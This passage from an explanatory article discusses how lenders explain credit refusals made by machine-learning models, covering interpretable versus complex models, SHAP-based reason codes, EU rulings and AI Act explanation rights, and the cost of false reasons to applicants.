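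One of the company models is more informative, because it used only 20 features and the company designed it to be easier to interpret. The study does not reveal which model got which result, but even the lowest result was 0.844, so this model closed at least 47 per cent of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. The model does not fully support Rudin's view either, because the company kept its method secret and she counts secret models as black boxes.

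A readable model makes it easier to choose which reasons to give. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, each feature adds its own amount to the log-odds, so a factor's Shapley share equals the fall in log-odds from improving that factor alone. The two columns that conflicted in the last example become identical. The lender still has to choose a reference to compare the applicant with, but the legal setting gives some guidance on that. Lenders who use a complex model should therefore be able to show that the extra accuracy is worth a harder and less certain choice of reasons.

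### The European rules

European law requires something different from a short list of reasons. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled an Austrian woman to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that a complex formula is not enough, but suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. That would be close to reporting a perturbation test. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

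Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but only where other EU law does not already give the same right. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Credit scoring should fall under the earlier date. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can already rely on it, and the data protection ruling is the safer basis for a request.

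### What a wrong reason costs the applicant

A plausible but false reason can lead an applicant to fix the wrong thing. Under the lender's linear model from the earlier example, the applicant would get the loan with a clean payment record but not with lower debt. If the refusal letter gives her debt as the reason, she may spend years paying it down and be refused again. If the credit bureau had recorded the missed payment by mistake and the letter had cited it, she could have had the record corrected and got the loan within weeks.

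A false reason can also hide discrimination. Congress wanted lenders to state their reasons partly because a lender who must explain a refusal is less likely to base it on race or sex. That works only if the letter gives the real reasons. Otherwise, a lender whose model relied on a protected characteristic could send letters about card balances, and each applicant would find the reason ordinary and be less likely to complain than if it were absurd.

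The applicant also cannot easily discover the mistake by following the advice. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, the suggestions worked for 80 per cent of applicants and averaged eight changes. For XGBoost, they worked for 36 per cent and averaged 62 changes, a quarter of which were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

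A refusal letter has room for about four reasons. In the perturbation test on complex models, improving the four features that the raw SHAP tools identified still left 87 per cent of applicants above the refusal threshold, compared with 98 per cent for four random features. An applicant who does everything the letter suggests will therefore probably be refused again whether or not the reasons were true, so she can learn almost nothing about their truth from the second refusal.
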